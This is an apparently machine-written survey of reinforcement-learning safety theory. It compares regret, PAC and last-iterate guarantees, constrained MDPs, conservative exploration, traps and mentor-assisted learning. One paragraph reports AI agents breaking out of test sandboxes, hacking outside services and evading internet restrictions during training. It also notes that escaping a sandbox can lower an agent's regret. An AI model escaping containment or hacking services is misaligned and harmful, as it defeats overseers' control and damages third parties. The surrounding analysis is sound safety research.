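The bandit algorithm lil'UCB has a margin with an iterated logarithm, like UBEV's, and plays bad arms only finitely often, but the last bad play can come very late. Liu and colleagues show this with two arms whose rewards are constant and differ by Δ. After roughly 1/Δ² plays, the worse arm's margin is only slightly above Δ. One more play would bring it below Δ, and the learner would never choose that arm again. The learner makes that last play only when the better arm's margin is smaller than the amount by which the worse arm's margin exceeds Δ, which is at most about Δ². This takes at least about 1/Δ⁴ plays of the better arm. If Δ is 0.01, that is 100 million rounds, compared with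 roughly 10,000 for elimination, ignoring constants and logarithms in both. The shortfall at round k can therefore be about k^(−1/4). This proves that lil'UCB misses the best rate, but it may still have a last-iterate guarantee at a slower one.

For tabular tasks with several states, Liu and colleagues' algorithm eliminates whole policies. To collect data, the learner replaces the task's rewards with its uncertainty about each state-action pair, which steers it toward the most uncertain pairs, and it uses only policies it hasn't yet eliminated. It then estimates the value of each remaining policy and drops the poor ones. The shortfall in episode k is at most √(S³AH⁵/k), up to constants and logarithms. But the algorithm has to list all A^(SH) deterministic policies, which is already 10¹² for the small task, so it can't be run on a task of realistic size.

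### Are regret-free guarantees weaker than asymptotic ones?

Palasamudram and colleagues call the regret-free guarantees of Majumdar and colleagues "significantly weaker than asymptotic guarantees", because they allow infinitely many non-optimal policies even if the failure probability is zero.

The claim is correct if both guarantees apply to the same sequence of shortfalls. If the shortfall tends to 0, then for any ε > 0 there is an episode k₀ after which every shortfall is below ε/2. The first k₀ episodes add at most k₀H/K to the average over K episodes, and this is also below ε/2 once K is large enough, so the average tends to 0. Expected regret is then sublinear too, because the shortfall in any episode is at most H. Learner C is a counterexample to the converse.

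The reason Palasamudram and colleagues give is less convincing. Their definition of an asymptotic guarantee requires only that the policy's value tends to the optimum, so it permits infinitely many non-optimal policies. Learner B satisfies it and is never optimal. The definition does exclude infinitely many mistakes above some fixed size. The distinction disappears if the learner chooses from a finite set of policies, as theirs does, because the value can then tend to the optimum only if the policy is eventually optimal.

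An asymptotic guarantee also implies nothing about how fast a learner converges. A learner whose shortfall in episode k is 1/(1 + ln k) converges, but it has lost about 73,000 by episode one million, when C has lost 10. Majumdar and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows like √K up to logarithmic factors, which no theorem about the limit alone can imply.

The comparison is also between different policies. Majumdar and colleagues score the policies that the learner runs, while Palasamudram and colleagues score only those that the algorithm outputs, ignoring the random actions their agent keeps taking at rate μ. On the reliable three-stage lock with ten buttons and μ = 0.1, an agent that knows the combination presses the right button with probability 0.91 at each stage. It opens the lock in about 75% of episodes, so it loses about 246,000 over a million episodes even if every policy it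 outputs is optimal. The agent's behaviour therefore isn't regret-free, although its outputs have an asymptotic guarantee.

Turning off the random actions is not enough to fix this. The argument with two treatments also shows that no learner with deterministic policies can converge to optimal behaviour with probability 1 on every bandit. If the learner gives treatment 2 to only finitely many patients in the 50% task, it has a positive probability of also giving it to only finitely many in the 60% task, where treatment 2 is better. The learner must either have some probability of failure, as elimination does, or keep exploring at random with a probability that fades to zero.

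The criticism is therefore sound for someone who trains in a simulator and keeps only the output. But when a learner acts in the real task, Majumdar and colleagues' theorem bounds a loss that the asymptotic theorem does not.

The table below shows what each guarantee implies when all of them apply to the policies the learner runs. "Impossible" means no learner with deterministic policies can have both guarantees on every task. Such a learner can't have the guarantee in the top row on every task either.

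| Guarantee | Does the shortfall tend to 0? | Finite PAC bound for small ε? | Sublinear regret with high probability? | Sublinear expected regret at all times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall tends to 0 with probability 1 | yes | no stated limit | yes, at no stated rate | yes, at no stated rate |
| PAC bound for one small tolerance | not necessarily | only for that tolerance and larger ones | not necessarily | impossible |
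| Sublinear regret with high probability | not necessarily | not necessarily | yes | not necessarily |
| Sublinear expected regret at all times | impossible | impossible | yes, but with a factor of 1/δ | yes |
| Uniform-PAC bound of order 1/ε² | yes, with probability at least 1 − δ | yes, for every tolerance | yes, of order √K | impossible |
| Last-iterate guarantee of order 1/√k | yes, at that rate, with probability at least 1 − δ | yes, for every tolerance | yes, of order √K | impossible |

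## Whether a small total is safe enough

The guarantees so far treat a shortfall as a number, whether the loss is a slower lap in a racing game or fewer recoveries in a hospital. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026) name healthcare, autonomous vehicles and power grids as areas where reinforcement learning remains hard to apply, because standard methods have no mechanism for safety during training or afterwards. In *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) warn that failures could be catastrophic once learning systems control vehicles and robots. They note that before the 2000s most theory of adaptive control concerned only behaviour in the limit, and they favour guarantees for a finite amount of data. A regret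 bound is one such guarantee, but it limits only the total shortfall.

Training can also put people at risk who have nothing to do with the task. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxed environments as the company's protection during research.

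Tabular regret bounds don't cover such systems. A large language model has far too many states for a table, and the bounds assume that the learner can take only the actions in the MDP. Regret also counts only reward, so if outside help raises an agent's score, breaking out of the sandbox lowers its regret.

### A hundred crashes or ten thousand delays

The objection applies to small tasks too. Suppose two delivery robots make 10,000 trips each. One follows an optimal policy on 9,900 trips and a policy that is certain to crash on the other 100, losing 1 each time. The other never crashes but is slightly late on every trip, losing 0.01 each time. Both have a regret of 100, so regret gives no reason to prefer the robot that never crashes.

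A defender of regret can answer that the designer chose the wrong rewards. If a crash is really 100 times as bad as a late arrival, the robots did equally badly. If a crash is 100,000 times as bad, the penalty for one should be 1,000, and the regrets become 100,000 and 100. This works, but regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss in an episode, so the new scale makes them 1,000 times as large. The designer must also decide in advance how many late parcels are as bad as one crash.

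Even with the right scale, a sum gives the hundredth crash the same weight as the first, and treats ten power cuts in a week the same as ten in a decade. A last-iterate guarantee limits the loss in any single late episode, but the early episodes can still be very bad.

The objection is weaker when the value is a probability of success, as in the reach-avoid bound of Majumdar and colleagues. A shortfall of 0.01 then means one extra failure per 100 episodes on average. Over 10,000 episodes, this adds about 100 failures, the same as for a learner that is certain to fail in 100 episodes and plays optimally in the rest. Regret therefore measures the harm in this case, although it doesn't reflect when the failures happen or who suffers them.

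### About 1,100 failures with zero regret

Regret counts only the failures beyond those the best policy would have had. Suppose the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and the learner tries again after each failure, as it does after the resets in Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm. Each success then comes with an average of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, failures. A learner that plays the best policy from the start has zero regret, but by its 10,000th success it has failed about 1,100 times.

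How often a learner with low regret fails depends on the task. Over 10,000 episodes, it would fail about 100 times if the best policy succeeds with probability 0.99, and about 5,000 times if that probability is 0.5. A learner with higher regret on a different task can therefore fail far less often. If the best policy never fails and the learner's success probability is 0.01 lower in every episode, its regret after 10,000 episodes is 100, but it has failed only about 100 times.

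No learning algorithm could have avoided the 1,100 failures, because no policy succeeds more often. The only ways to avoid them are to not attempt the task or to change it, for example by letting the robot stop and call for help. Deciding whether to do either requires an absolute limit on risk. A regret bound can't replace that limit, because it holds equally for easy tasks and for tasks in which even the best policy usually fails.

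### How often the total is very large

The total itself also varies between runs, and the usual bounds put little or no limit on the worst ones.

*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) cites Fan and Glynn's 2024 finding that bandit algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret, in the sense of Lai and Robbins, can have extremely heavy tails. The probability of a large regret falls off as in a truncated Cauchy distribution, where a loss ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. Suppose the chance of losing at least x cures is 1/x, for every x from 1 up to a maximum loss of 10,000. The average loss is then only about 10 cures, but one run in 1,000 loses at least 1,000.

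When a treatment looks worse, these algorithms give it to as few patients as Lai and Robbins's theorem allows. If the better treatment does badly early on by chance, the algorithm rarely tries it again, so it can keep giving most patients the worse treatment for a very long time. Simchi-Levi and colleagues have since designed bandit policies that make large losses exponentially rare while keeping expected regret at or near the best worst-case rate.

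Khodadadian and Moharrami prove what they describe as the first results of this kind for standard optimistic algorithms in tabular tasks with several steps. Their version of UCBVI uses a larger exploration bonus,

(steps remaining) × √((0.35 S + μK^α) / n),

where n is the number of visits and the user chooses μ above 0 and α between 0 and 1. The usual bonus has a logarithm of K in place of K^α. Up to constants in the exponent of the first term, the chance that the regret exceeds x is at most

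exp(−(x − m)² / (H³K)) + SAHK·exp(−2μK^α),

for x above a baseline m of order H³SA(S + K^α)/gap, where the gap is the smallest loss from any suboptimal action. The first term covers ordinary luck and falls as fast as the tail of a normal distribution. The second is the chance that the learner's margins fail at some point in the run, and it doesn't depend on x.

A larger α makes disasters rarer but raises the ordinary loss. With K = 1,000,000 episodes, μ = 1 and α = 1/2, K^α is 1,000, while the natural logarithm of K is about 14. The chance that the margins fail is then negligible, roughly e^(−2000), but the baseline m is about 70 times as high as with the logarithm. With α = 1, the bound on expected regret grows linearly with K, so it no longer shows that the learner improves.

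Khodadadian and Moharrami also analyse a bonus that depends on the current episode number, for users who don't know K. Once x passes a certain point, the tail bound for this bonus keeps falling like exp(−(x/H)^α). For Q-learning with bonuses, they prove a bound of the same form as the first one, with a higher baseline.

The theorem's constants are so large that in the small task used earlier (S = 4, A = 10, H = 3), with a gap of 0.1, μ = 1 and α = 1/2, the baseline m exceeds the most any learner could lose until about episode 200 billion. The theorem also concerns how totals vary between runs. A run with an ordinary total can still get that total from a few disasters, so a light tail doesn't resolve the objection about crashes and delays.

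### Violations that cancel out

A more direct reply is to take safety out of the reward and measure it separately. In a constrained MDP, the learner maximises its reward subject to limits on other quantities. A delivery robot might maximise its reward while keeping its chance of a collision at or below 0.05 per trip. The learner then has two regrets, one for lost reward and one for breaking the limit.

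There are two ways to add up the violations, and Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyse both. The signed version is

Σ (risk of policy k − 0.05),

in which a very safe episode offsets an unsafe one. The stronger version counts only the positive terms,

Σ max(0, risk of policy k − 0.05).

Suppose the robot alternates between a risky policy, with a collision probability of 0.10, and a cautious one that never collides. Its signed violations of +0.05 and −0.05 cancel, so the signed regret is zero after every second trip. The stronger regret after 10,000 trips is 5,000 × 0.05 = 250.

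Gains and losses in reward can cancel too. If the best policy within the limit earns 0.8 per trip, the risky one 0.9 and the cautious one 0.7, an algorithm that alternates between the risky and cautious policies has zero signed reward regret. Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) that an algorithm can have zero regret for both reward and constraint violations while being unsafe in every second episode.

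Many practical algorithms swing back and forth like this. They multiply violations of the limit by a weight λ and subtract the resulting penalty from the reward. After an unsafe policy, they raise λ by a step size η times the violation, and after a cautious one they lower it. When λ is low, the learner takes risks, so λ rises until the learner becomes too cautious, and then λ falls again. The average over all the policies approaches the best solution, but the current policy may keep circling around it. Müller and colleagues stress that these oscillations are a property of the method rather than a weakness of the proofs, and they cite experiments in which they appear.

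Efroni and colleagues avoid the problem with linear programming. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all steps, states and actions, of the probability of being in that state and taking that action at that step, multiplied by the reward. The expected amount of each constrained quantity has the same form. With these probabilities as the unknowns, finding the best policy within the limits is a linear program, which standard software can solve. Their two linear-programming algorithms have √K bounds on the stronger regret, both for reward and for violations. For two faster algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers (adjustable weights on the constraints), they could prove only signed bounds, and they left open whether those could be improved.

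*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives one answer. Its algorithm first plays a strictly safe policy for K′ episodes, which costs at most K′H in reward and breaks no limit, and only then starts optimistic exploration. Müller and colleagues wanted a method that needs less computation and no prior knowledge of the task. They change the price update from

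λ ← λ + η × violation

to

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η × violation,

where τ is a small positive number, and keep λ within fixed limits. The price now shrinks slightly at every step, which damps the swings. They also add a small reward for randomness in the policy. With both changes and exact values, the policies converge to the solution of a slightly altered problem, which is close to the original one if τ is small. In an unknown task, the stronger regret grows more slowly than K. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare.

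The right sum depends on what the limit is for. The alternating robot averages 500 collisions in 10,000 trips, the same as a robot with a steady risk of 0.05. If only the number of collisions matters, the signed sum measures it correctly. The stronger sum is better when everyone affected is entitled to a risk within the limit, because the alternating robot exposes people to twice the permitted risk on every second trip. It is also better when harm begins at the limit, as with a toxic dose, because giving the next patient a low dose doesn't help the one who had too much.

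The stronger regret can still be the same for a few severe violations as for many slight ones, but it bounds the number of severe violations. If the total after 10,000 episodes is 100, at most 1,000 episodes exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more.

### Keeping close to a known baseline

Another reply is to limit how much the learner experiments. Conservative exploration starts from a baseline policy with known performance and, with high probability, keeps the learner's total close to or above what that policy would have earned. Efroni and colleagues explain that such algorithms build up a budget, for example by playing the baseline, and use it for exploratory actions.

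Suppose a hospital's current treatment cures 50% of patients, and the hospital will accept at most 10% fewer cures while testing a new one. The expected total must then always be at least 0.45 cures per patient. After 100 patients on the current treatment, the expected total is 50 cures. Even if the new treatment cured nobody, the hospital could give it to the next 11 patients, because 0.45 × 111 is just under 50. If the results are good, the hospital can count on some cures from the new treatment too, and can test it faster.

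This limit is also on the hospital's total, so gains can offset losses and individual patients are not protected. After 1,000 patients on the current treatment, the hospital could give 111 patients in a row a treatment that cures nobody and still meet the requirement.

Efroni and colleagues say that these algorithms perform poorly in practice because they are too conservative. They also describe an extension by Zheng and Ratliff that keeps every policy within the constraints with high probability. This extension assumes that the learner already knows the transition probabilities, that the task is ergodic (here, that every policy keeps visiting every state) and that the initial policy is safe. Constrained Policy Optimization, a more practical method, replaces its baseline with the improved policy at every iteration.

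The most cautious option is not to explore at all. Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, note that designers often have to rule out exploration where entering a forbidden state would do irreversible harm, and must train on recorded data instead. Their model, RADT, learns from recordings of random behaviour. They make two copies of each recording, one with an imaginary forbidden region that the run missed, labelled a success, and one with a region that it passed through, labelled a failure. The model can learn from these examples of failure even if no recorded run entered a truly dangerous region. Li and Zitnik support the method with experiments but don't offer a regret bound.

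### A risk limit for every policy

Mazumdar and colleagues let the learner explore, but every policy it uses must have a risk of at most p, where risk is the probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal. Each step has a cost between −1 and 1, and the learner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that meet the limit. A run can continue after entering an unsafe state. For example, a robot may stray into a restricted area, drive out and continue to the goal.

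The learner needs a safe way to begin. Mazumdar and colleagues assume that, in every state from which it could step into an unsafe one, it knows a safe action whose chance of doing so is at most h. Its baseline policy takes this action with probability q and otherwise picks one of the others at random. In the worst case all the others lead straight to an unsafe state, so the risk per step is at most

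qh + (1 − q).

If no run lasts longer than T_max steps, the total risk is at most T_max times this per-step bound. The total risk stays within p if q is at least (1 − p/T_max)/(1 − h). With p = 0.5, T_max = 5 and h = 0, the learner must take the safe action at least 90% of the time, which leaves up to 10% for collecting data on the other actions.

Before each episode, the learner forms a set of plausible models from its data and uses a linear program to look for the cheapest policy in any of them. It is optimistic about cost but pessimistic about risk. A policy passes only if the expected sum, over the steps before the run reaches an unsafe state or the goal, of

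κ̂ + 3ε̂

is at most p. Here κ̂ is the estimated chance that the action leads directly to an unsafe state, and ε̂ is the total margin of error on the action's transition probabilities.

The factor of 3 covers every way the estimate could be too low. One ε̂ allows for the error in κ̂. The other two allow for the gap between the true model and the plausible model used for planning, since each may differ from the observed frequencies by up to ε̂. If no policy passes, as happens at first when the margins are wide, the learner plays the baseline. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy it uses has a true risk of at most p, so none can outperform the best policy within that limit, and the regret has no negative terms that could offset bad episodes.

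The pessimistic test slows learning because it may reject even the best policy. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the best policy has a risk of 0.5, and the margins currently add 0.1 to every policy's score. The best policy scores 0.6 and fails. A baseline with a risk of 0.1 scores 0.2, so the learner can choose the best policy 75% of the time and the baseline otherwise. The combined score is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the baseline's risk were 0.39, it would score 0.49, and the learner could use the best policy only about 9% of the time.

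The regret bound therefore depends on the room between the limit and the baseline's risk, p_s. For the linear-programming algorithm, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ,

R(K) = Õ(S√(A·T_max³·K) / (p − p_s)).

### The hard limit on the length of a run

This bound and the baseline both use T_max, a fixed number of steps within which every run reaches the goal. Mazumdar and colleagues infer that T_max exists from their assumption that the run reaches the goal in finite time with probability 1 under every policy, but that doesn't follow. Someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads will finish with probability 1, yet no fixed number of tosses is certain to be enough. Similarly, there is no T_max for a robot that sometimes stays where it is, like the agent in Majumdar and colleagues' grid. The existence of T_max is an extra assumption, which holds in tasks that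 cut runs off after a fixed number of steps or have no loops.

The gap is easy to repair for the baseline. If the risk per step is at most r, the total risk is at most r times the expected length of the run, so an upper limit on the expected length under the baseline can replace T_max. The regret proof would need more work because it adds up errors over exactly T_max steps. One could try dividing long runs into intervals, as Cohen and colleagues did for shortest-path problems.

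### The factor that disappears from the second bound

The solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the set of allowed solutions, so a small change in the estimates can send it to a different corner. The learner's policy may then change abruptly from one episode to the next. Mazumdar and colleagues' main algorithm smooths this out with entropy regularisation, a bonus for spreading visits over more actions, much like the reward for randomness that Müller and colleagues use. For this algorithm they state a regret bound of

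R(K) = Õ(S√(A·T_max³·K)),

without the factor 1/(p − p_s). They conclude that a baseline close to the limit no longer spoils the guarantee.

The proof doesn't support this. The weight on the entropy bonus is

w = 8T_max² / ((p − p_s) · ln(2T_max/(T_max + η))),

where η is a small constant, so the missing factor is inside w. Near the end, the proof bounds the regret caused by the bonus by

(w/(2T_max)) · ln(2T_max/η) × (the expected sum of the margins ε̂ over the run).

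The sum of the margins is of order S√(A·T_max·K), and w/(2T_max) is of order T_max/(p − p_s). Their product is S√(A·T_max³·K)/(p − p_s), the same rate as for the linear-programming algorithm. The last line of the proof drops 1/(p − p_s), although Õ may omit only constant and logarithmic factors. With T_max = 5 and η = 0.1, this part of the bound is about seven times as large as the corresponding part for the linear-programming algorithm.

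The rate might still be true for some other reason, but there is cause to doubt it. Both algorithms use the same pessimistic test, so neither can leave the baseline sooner than the other when given the same data.

### The five-state test

Mazumdar and colleagues compare the algorithms on a task with five states, a limit of p = 0.5 and T_max = 5. Negative costs act as rewards.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
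|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | to state 2 (90%) or state 3 (10%), cost −0.1 | to state 2 (10%) or state 3 (90%), cost −0.1 |
| 2 | to the unsafe state (80%) or the goal (20%), cost −0.2 | to state 3 (20%) or the goal (80%), cost −0.1 |
| 3 | to the unsafe state (80%) or the goal (20%), cost −0.4 | to the goal, cost −0.1 |

Action 2 is safe in states 2 and 3, and the baseline takes it there 90% of the time. The best policy within the limit takes the safe action in state 2 and the dangerous but lower-cost action in state 3. In state 1 it picks action 1 with probability 0.46, which brings its probability of entering the unsafe state to exactly 0.5. Its expected cost is about −0.40, compared with −0.23 for the baseline. A learner with zero regret would therefore enter the unsafe state in about 5,000 of 10,000 episodes.

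The risk of both algorithms' policies, averaged over five runs, stayed below the limit in every episode. The algorithm with the entropy bonus had lower total regret, and its regret varied much less from episode to episode. Its regret was even lower when it knew in advance that only states 2 and 3 can lead directly to the unsafe state, because it could then act freely in state 1 while following the baseline.

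These results support the claim that entropy makes learning smoother, but they don't show that the factor 1/(p − p_s) has gone. The paper gives the baseline's risk as 0.116, while the listed transition probabilities give 0.087. With either figure, p − p_s is about 0.4 and the factor is only about 2.5. Testing whether the factor has gone would need a baseline with a risk much closer to the limit. The example is also easier than the general problem, because its unsafe state ends the run, so the learner never has to recover, and it has no loops, so no run takes more than three steps.

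A limit of 0.5 is also very loose for anything dangerous. Lowering it to p = 0.001 would still allow an average of 1,000 entries into unsafe states over a million episodes, and it would make the test far harder to pass. In the five-state task with 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, the baseline would try each action in state 1 about 50,000 times. Even at the end of the run, the margins for that first step alone would add about 0.1 to every policy's score, so no policy would ever pass and the learner would play the baseline throughout.

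## Whether mistakes can be undone

The regret bounds so far assume that the learner can recover from a mistake, either because the task restarts or because its own actions can take it back to good states. A trap is a state, or set of states, from which the learner can no longer reach good outcomes. A single trap can make sublinear regret impossible.

Wang and Si's task shows how an irreversible first action can make regret grow in proportion to the number of steps. The action is like a choice between two doors, one to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to a room that gives 0. The learner can't tell which is which, so it picks the left door with the same probability q whichever door is good. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − q)T if the left door is good and qT if the right one is. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. A bandit learner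 also starts with a guess, but a wrong guess loses reward in only one round.

Leike gives the same example, from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, and concludes that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in general environments.

### Optimal from inside the trap

An asymptotic guarantee is still possible in the two-door task. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) compares the learner's expected future reward with the most it could still get, given what has already happened. Behind the wrong door both are 0, so the learner has no shortfall from step 2 onwards and is asymptotically optimal, even though its regret is T.

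When a task restarts, a shortfall that tends to zero implies sublinear regret, because every shortfall is measured from the same starting state. Without restarts, this requires an extra assumption, which Leike and colleagues call recoverability. An environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the difference in expected value at step t tends to zero between an agent that has followed the optimal policy from the beginning and one that behaved as badly as possible until step t and then switched to the optimal policy.

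Discounting can make an environment unrecoverable even if an agent can always get back from its mistakes. Suppose an agent that has behaved badly needs 50 steps without reward to get back, while one that has behaved well earns 1 per step throughout. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, those 50 steps carry about 40% of the remaining weight however late they come, so the environment isn't recoverable. The loss shrinks if the agent grows more patient with time. With weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t, the 50 steps carry about 22% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 2.5% at step one million.

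Leike and colleagues prove that an agent whose expected shortfall tends to zero has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets mild conditions. One such agent uses Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling). It draws an environment from its posterior, acts for a long stretch as if that environment were the true one, and then draws another. Its expected shortfall tends to zero in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The theorems give no rate for the shortfall or the regret.

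In environments that aren't recoverable, even an agent that knows everything can have linear regret if it discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, it prefers a single reward of 1 now to a reward of 0.9 at every later step, so it forgoes 0.9 per step forever.

Leike also points out that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. It requires the agent to explore them, since any of them might contain something valuable. So in an environment with traps, an agent either gets caught in one or isn't asymptotically optimal.

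### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It covers agents that become asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. This class includes environments that change over time, hide information from the agent and never restart.

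The theorem's one assumption about the true environment is that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. The paper calls this No Heaven. The assumption allows occasional rewards of 1, even infinitely many, but rules out near-maximal rewards for most of the period the agent cares about. An agent that had found such rewards could safely stop exploring.

Under this assumption, if the agent's shortfall tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or without such recurring opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and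 colleagues call an agent without these opportunities incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have ways to destroy itself.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose a robot keeps passing the top of a stairwell. It has driven over the edge ten times and survived, but never does it again. A rival world could behave exactly like the true one until the eleventh attempt, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program can calculate the rival world's probabilities too, so the robot must be asymptotically optimal there. But because the robot never makes the eleventh attempt, it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the rival world, it could get a value of 1 every time it passes the stairwell, but its actual value stays below 1 by some margin. This shortfall doesn't tend to zero, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

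The robot must therefore make an eleventh attempt, and by the same argument a twelfth, and so on forever. Induction on the number of steps extends the argument from single actions to longer plans. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is 0.

The conclusion is slightly weaker if only the agent's average shortfall tends to zero. Opportunities for destruction may then continue forever, but not in any recognisable situation that takes up a fixed share of the agent's time.

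Like the positive results about limits, this theorem sets no time limit, so the destruction it predicts could be a trillion steps away. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. If the owner bricks up the stairwell, the robot counts as incapacitated because it can no longer fall down the stairs, but it is unharmed. But the theorem holds for every event, so it applies to any definition of destruction, and Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the definition open.

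The weak point is the requirement that the agent do well in the rival world. If we treat "the eleventh fall leads to paradise" as too unlikely to matter, the agent can stop. An example in the paper shows that a Bayesian agent does this by itself. A safe action always pays 0.5. A second action either pays 0 forever, which the agent initially gives a probability of one half, or pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, while never trying it is worth 0.5. If the action fails at step 100, the agent's probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

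This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because the action might start to give reward at step 101. Cohen and colleagues still think its behaviour is reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he never tried it. But the agent's behaviour now depends entirely on its prior beliefs, and Leike shows that a sufficiently bad prior can stop a Bayesian agent from taking even one exploratory action.

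Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee's policy performs at least as well as the mentor's.

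Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty of 30 per step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

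However, Mentee's guarantee also compares values from wherever Mentee is, so Mentee could satisfy it while stuck in a trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising badly while acting on its own.

### A sum of risks and a chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, put the danger into the score itself. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Let μ_t be the probability of getting through step t without one, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is then the product

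μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T,

and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

Adding up the same risks can make them look small. If the agent's risk is 0.0001 at every step and the mentor has no risk, the additive loss over 100,000 steps is 10, out of a possible 100,000. But the agent's chance of surviving all those steps is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005%.

| Risk at each step | Sum of the risks over 100,000 steps | Chance of no catastrophe |
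|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.01 | 99% |

An agent has a positive chance of surviving forever only if its risks over all steps have a finite sum. Even logarithmic growth in that sum is too fast. If the risk at step t is 1/(t + 1), the risks over the first 100,000 steps add up to only about 11, but the agent's chance of surviving those steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 100,000/100,001, or 1 in 100,001.

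Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for subconstant regret, meaning that the total regret over a run of T steps tends to zero as T grows. Although risk accumulates during a run, the total can shrink as T grows because T is the planned length, and an agent that plans for a longer run is more careful from the start. The sum of the risks is misleading here only when it is allowed to grow. The chance of a catastrophe is never larger than the sum, so driving the sum to zero also drives that chance to zero. Their algorithm has the same bound for the sum as for the product.

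### When asking a mentor is enough

In this model, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action for that input. The agent never observes the risks, because in reality we see only whether a catastrophe happened. The agent must also become self-sufficient, so the number of questions it asks must grow more slowly than T.

To learn anything from an answer, the agent has to apply it to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that copying the mentor's action from an input at distance r changes the chance of survival by at most L × r, for some constant L. This rules out sudden jumps in risk. If the risk rises from 0 to 1 within a centimetre, L is at least 100 per metre, so knowing what is safe a centimetre away guarantees nothing. They reply that a good description of the situation would place two such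 inputs far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know this description as long as it can measure how unfamiliar an input is.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks too rarely can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, in a run of a million steps with L = 1. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each decides which of two actions is safe there. The other action has a risk that rises from 0 at the edges of the section to 0.00005 in the middle, or 0.000025 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. The risks add up to about 11, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor survives for certain. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions an algorithm asks grows more slowly than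 T, its worst-case regret tends to 1, the maximum, as T grows.

The construction works because the mentor may follow any of 2^10,000 patterns. The positive result assumes instead that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. Rules of the form "brake if the distance is below c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at 20 metres but not at 10. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are random and never too concentrated in one region. If an adversary picks each input, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force. Ordinary online learning, with no catastrophes, is possible under the same conditions.

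The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. At each step it does the following.

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks at the action that policy recommends.
3. If it has recorded the mentor choosing the same action for a sufficiently similar input, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it.

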